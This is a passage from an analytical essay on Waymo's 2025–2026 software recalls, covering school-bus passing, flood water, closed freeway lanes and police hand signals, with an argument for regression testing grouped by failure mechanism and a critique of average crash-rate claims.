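In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. Its cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new predictions led the software in some cars to classify the car as blocking a stopped school bus or another priority vehicle. Those cars then drove on while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

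This was a regression even if no network had forgotten anything. With the old predictions, the feature had not caused the problem, so testing either part alone could easily have missed it. A regression test of the whole car at a stopped school bus would have been more likely to catch it.

Waymo's field monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. In October, engineers investigated why its vehicles were passing more buses and found the cause. Waymo decided on 30 October to release a fix outside its normal schedule and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. In December, it recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

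The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented more illegal passes, 19 according to Michigan Public (2025), including one in which a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. In a letter quoted by Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the district wrote that the updates were "clearly not working as intended".

The recall dealt with one cause, but NHTSA's inquiry covered a much broader behaviour, which included passing a school bus that was about to load passengers, was loading or unloading them, had just begun to finish, or had its stop arm out at any time. The broader behaviour is the better category for a retest, because a child in the road is in danger whatever made the car move.

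In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the update had failed. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the update, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. These later violations show that the cars were still passing school buses, but their larger share does not by itself show that the update had no effect. The faulty version was in wide use for about two months, and the period since has been about six times as long, so even if the update had halved the rate of violations, three-quarters of them would have come after it.

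#### Flood water

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* reports that this happened in San Antonio, Texas, during severe weather.

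The car detected the flooding correctly but responded wrongly, so more images of floods would not have fixed the failure. The same day, Waymo added weather restrictions and changed its maps to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. It then recalled 3,791 vehicles. These changes were an interim remedy, and NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final one. Until Waymo changes how the cars respond to flooding, their safety depends on predicting where it will occur.

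#### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's attempts to keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes took up much of 2026:

| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six drove past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | New restrictions, then a recall and new software from 16 June |
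| 25 June | Began to return to freeways | |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight entered closed lanes | Waymo reduced the cars' exposure to closures on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three entered lanes closed off with cones | More restrictions, and a state ban on driverless freeway trips in California |

The first three rows come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which attributes the Bay Area entries to cars failing to recognise the work zones, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The June software addressed both causes and slowed a car when it detected that it might be in a work zone. Waymo also added better information about planned closures and more help from remote staff.

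The autumn entries covered a wider range of closures. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese account of the November filing, lists patrol cars and work vehicles alongside cones as means of closing the lanes. Rzeczpospolita's *Policja spowalniała ruch. Robotaksówka Waymo próbowała ominąć radiowozy* describes how a Waymo car in San Francisco tried on 6 November to get past police vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. A test of construction zones would not necessarily have included that situation. Similarly, the April improvements came after cars missed signs at ramps, but the next failures occurred among cones.

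Narrow categories explain only part of this. The three cars on 9 November drove into coned-off roadworks, which the June recall had covered, and the restriction that took effect on 6 November did not stop them either. Infobae (2026) describes the restriction's purpose as reducing exposure to closures, which is weaker than preventing it. A restriction that relies on lists of planned roadworks would miss a lane that a crew closes without notice, but the published accounts do not establish that this happened.

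The available counts also cannot show whether the June software lowered the failure rate. The June report counts the cars that entered work zones but not those that handled closures correctly. The later count starts on 1 October, so it leaves out the summer. The fleet grew too, from 3,871 recalled vehicles in June to 4,488 in November. The entries into work zones were clustered, with seven on one day in May and three on one day in November, perhaps because several cars met the same closure. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public collection of reported failures, lists all 13 spring entries as one case.

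California's Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permits on 11 November to bar driverless trips on freeways, which it called an "imminent hazard to public safety". *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction covers driverless testing as well as the taxi service. Waymo then stopped freeway trips in all five areas where it had offered them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The DMV's restriction is much easier to enforce than the 6 November limit, because the software needs only a map of freeways, not a list of closures.

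Waymo filed a second freeway recall on 19 November. It was still working on a remedy at the end of the month, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Before it lifts the ban, the department wants evidence that the cars detect closures and emergency vehicles and respond correctly, according to Auto.cz's *Autonomní taxíky Waymo nesmí na kalifornské dálnice. Stahují se ze všech*. Waymo can collect some of that evidence now because it still tests on freeways with trained staff at the wheel, as SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* notes. To be convincing, the results should separately count the encounters the cars handled correctly with ramp signs, cones, work vehicles and police.

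#### Hand signals

Waymo's other recall of 19 November concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. In May, a car stopped at an officer's signal. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors, and once the intersection looked clear, the car moved off and hit a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction. Tiền Phong reports that Waymo found the software did not reliably keep obeying the signal while the officer was out of view. Waymo knew of no other collision with this cause and finished installing an update on 6 November.

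Grouping these failures by mechanism rather than by object shows that several of those involving water, buses, cones and officers look alike. The car detected a reason to stop or stay stopped, then went ahead because something else took priority or because the reason was no longer visible. The haul trucks that drove off while operators were boarding had a similar weakness. It is unknown whether Waymo's cases share any software, so one fix might not cover them all, but one set of tests could. Testers could take each signal that should keep a car stopped, hide it for a few seconds or add another hazard that gives the car a reason to move, and check that the car stays put.

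### A low crash rate and an unresolved category

Waymo claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Rivers. The Los Angeles Times reports the company's claim that they are 13 times safer for crashes involving pedestrians, based on 170 million driverless miles. Waymo made these comparisons itself, and the results depend on which human drivers and roads it chose. Even if the figures are exactly right, they don't conflict with the recalls.

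An average crash rate, like a network's overall error rate, gives little weight to rare conditions. Suppose human drivers have 100 serious crashes over some distance, of which 0.1 happen in closed lanes. A driverless fleet that is ten times worse in closed lanes and 95% better everywhere else would have one crash in closed lanes and about five elsewhere over the same distance. It would have 94% fewer crashes overall, but the danger to road workers would be ten times as high.

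A crash rate also leaves out dangerous events that don't end in a crash. Waymo reports no collisions in the 11 autumn entries, but if those entries were independent, that record would be consistent with a collision probability of up to 24% per entry, at 95% confidence. At half a million trips a week, even a failure that occurs once in a million trips will happen about every two weeks.

The average is the right figure for deciding whether replacing human drivers with these cars would reduce crashes overall. To decide whether the cars should be on a freeway at night while a crew is working behind a row of cones, the regulator needs the failure rate at closures instead. The regulator can keep the cars off freeways without giving up the benefit on city streets.
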